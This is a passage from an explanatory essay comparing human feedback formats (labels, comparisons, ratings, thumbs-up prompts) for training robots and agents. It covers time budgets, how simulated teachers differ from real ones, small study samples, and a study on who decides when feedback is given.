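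| Budget | Labels | Comparisons | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 answers | 100 labels, 60% success | 100 comparisons, 70% success | Comparisons |
| 15 minutes | 225 labels, 75% success | 100 comparisons, 70% success | Labels |

If success rises steadily between 100 and 225 labels, the arm reaches 70% after about 183 labels. Labelling is therefore faster whenever a comparison takes more than 1.83 times as long as a label. White and colleagues' participants took about 1.6 times as long over a comparison as over a label overall, which would favour comparisons, but the ratio was more than two on Cheetah, which would favour labels. The faster format could therefore differ between two robots in the same study.

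Long background texts would favor comparisons. Suppose the teacher needs 60 seconds to read the background to a question and 10 seconds to read each reply. A label then takes 70 seconds and a comparison 80, so she could give only 114 labels in the time 100 comparisons take. With the same learning curves, those labels would bring the model to about 62%, which is still lower than the comparisons would bring it.

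Giving each format the same number of minutes isn't a perfect comparison either, because it ignores how tiring the work is and how long the robot takes to produce the recordings. In the minigolf study, both groups saw 80 swings, but participants with all the controls could make many more decisions about them. Matching the number of swings is fair if robot time is scarce, but perhaps not if the teacher's time is.

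### Errors that simulated teachers don't make

Tests with simulated teachers can favour formats that would be hard for people. A program can apply a 17-level scale consistently, put five similar pictures in order, or give an exact reward for a set of joint angles. It can also answer ten thousand questions without the boredom that would affect a person's answers.

*On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, lists ways real teachers differ. People get tired or distracted, misunderstand the task, or repeat the same answer to save effort. They also work at uneven speeds, and one person who departed from the usual schedule disrupted a training run by Christiano and colleagues. Kaufmann and Ball's team knew of no study that had tried to measure the effect of fatigue in reinforcement learning.

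Adding random errors to a program's answers doesn't reproduce these problems. Suppose a program and a person each get one comparison in five wrong. The program errs at random, but the person errs only because she always prefers the slower of two successful button presses, which she thinks is safer. With more answers, the program's errors tend to cancel out, while the person's keep training the agent to press slowly.

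The simulated noise in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* has a similar weakness. It mainly flips comparisons between segments with similar returns, which the researchers acknowledge may underestimate errors from wrong clicks and misunderstandings. They also apply the same noise setting to every format, but people may be much noisier in one format than another, as Shah and colleagues found when participants estimated distances between cities. In a simulation with more noise in scores than in comparisons, a different format could perform best.

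### Small samples and somebody else's goal

Many human studies are too small to tell a modest advantage from luck. Coroiu and colleagues screened 199 records published from 2020 to 2025 and kept 20 studies, all of which had real participants and measured effects on both the robot and the people. They describe ten as pilots with fewer than 25 participants and only five as larger studies. Even the larger studies did not recruit participants who represented the robots' intended users.

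The groupwise study had only ten participants, too few to establish much. If groups and pairs worked equally well, and so each had an even chance of winning a session, one or the other would still win at least seven of the ten sessions about 34% of the time. Simulated tests often have a similar problem, because many rely on only three to five training runs and results can vary widely between runs.

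Researchers and the people teaching the agent can also disagree about what counts as success. In most of these experiments, the researchers score the agent with a reward function they chose themselves. In Beierling and colleagues' earlier studies, some participants preferred a smooth, graceful golf swing to one that hit the target. A participant who taught the robot that swing would have met her own standard but scored as a failure, because the researchers counted only balls that went straight into the hole.

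The same problem arises with language. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues cite experiments by Ziegler and others in which researchers and paid workers agreed on only 38% of judgements in a sentiment task and 46% in a summarisation task. The researchers agreed with each other 60% of the time on a small set of examples. A format that recorded the workers' opinions perfectly could still have scored badly when judged against the researchers' opinions.

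A feedback format can also earn a high score from the environment for reasons unrelated to how well it conveys what people want. Christiano and colleagues' driving agent, trained on human comparisons, outscored one trained on the true reward because people's idea of good driving happened to help it earn points. This shows that human feedback can be more useful than a game's own score, but not that comparisons convey people's wishes better than ratings or labels would.

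### Two buttons, but who decides when to press them?

The quality of answers can change even when the format stays the same. Coroiu and colleagues tested this in a virtual workshop, where participants sorted objects while a robot moved crates around them. Everyone gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on whether the robot had kept enough distance from others. Twenty-three people chose when to answer, while the program prompted the other 21 after every third crate the robot delivered to a conveyor belt.

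| | Participant chose when | Program asked |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of answers | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Average share of positive answers | 78% | 93% |

A questionnaire afterwards measured how safe people had felt. The answers they had volunteered reflected this much better than the answers the program had requested. There was no clear difference between the two in mental effort or in time spent on each answer.

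Information theory suggests one reason why fewer answers could be more useful. If 93% of answers are positive, each can carry at most 0.37 bits, or 3.4 bits for 9.2 answers. If 78% are positive, the limit is 0.76 bits per answer, or 4.0 bits for 5.2 answers. These limits don't measure how much information the answers conveyed.

Timing may explain the result better than whether the program or the person initiated the feedback. The program asked for feedback just after the robot had completed a delivery, when people may have been inclined to approve and any worrying moment might have passed long before. Coroiu and colleagues also note that the robot always stopped before a collision, so a participant could feel unsafe and still think the distance had technically been enough. If the program had asked right after a close pass, the answers might have been as useful as the feedback people volunteered.

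The experiment measured the quality of the answers but didn't use them to train a robot. The researchers also excluded four people who gave no feedback. These four were presumably free to choose when to answer, since the program prompted everyone else. Excluding them makes volunteered feedback look more dependable than it was, because a robot that waits for feedback learns nothing from someone who never gives any.
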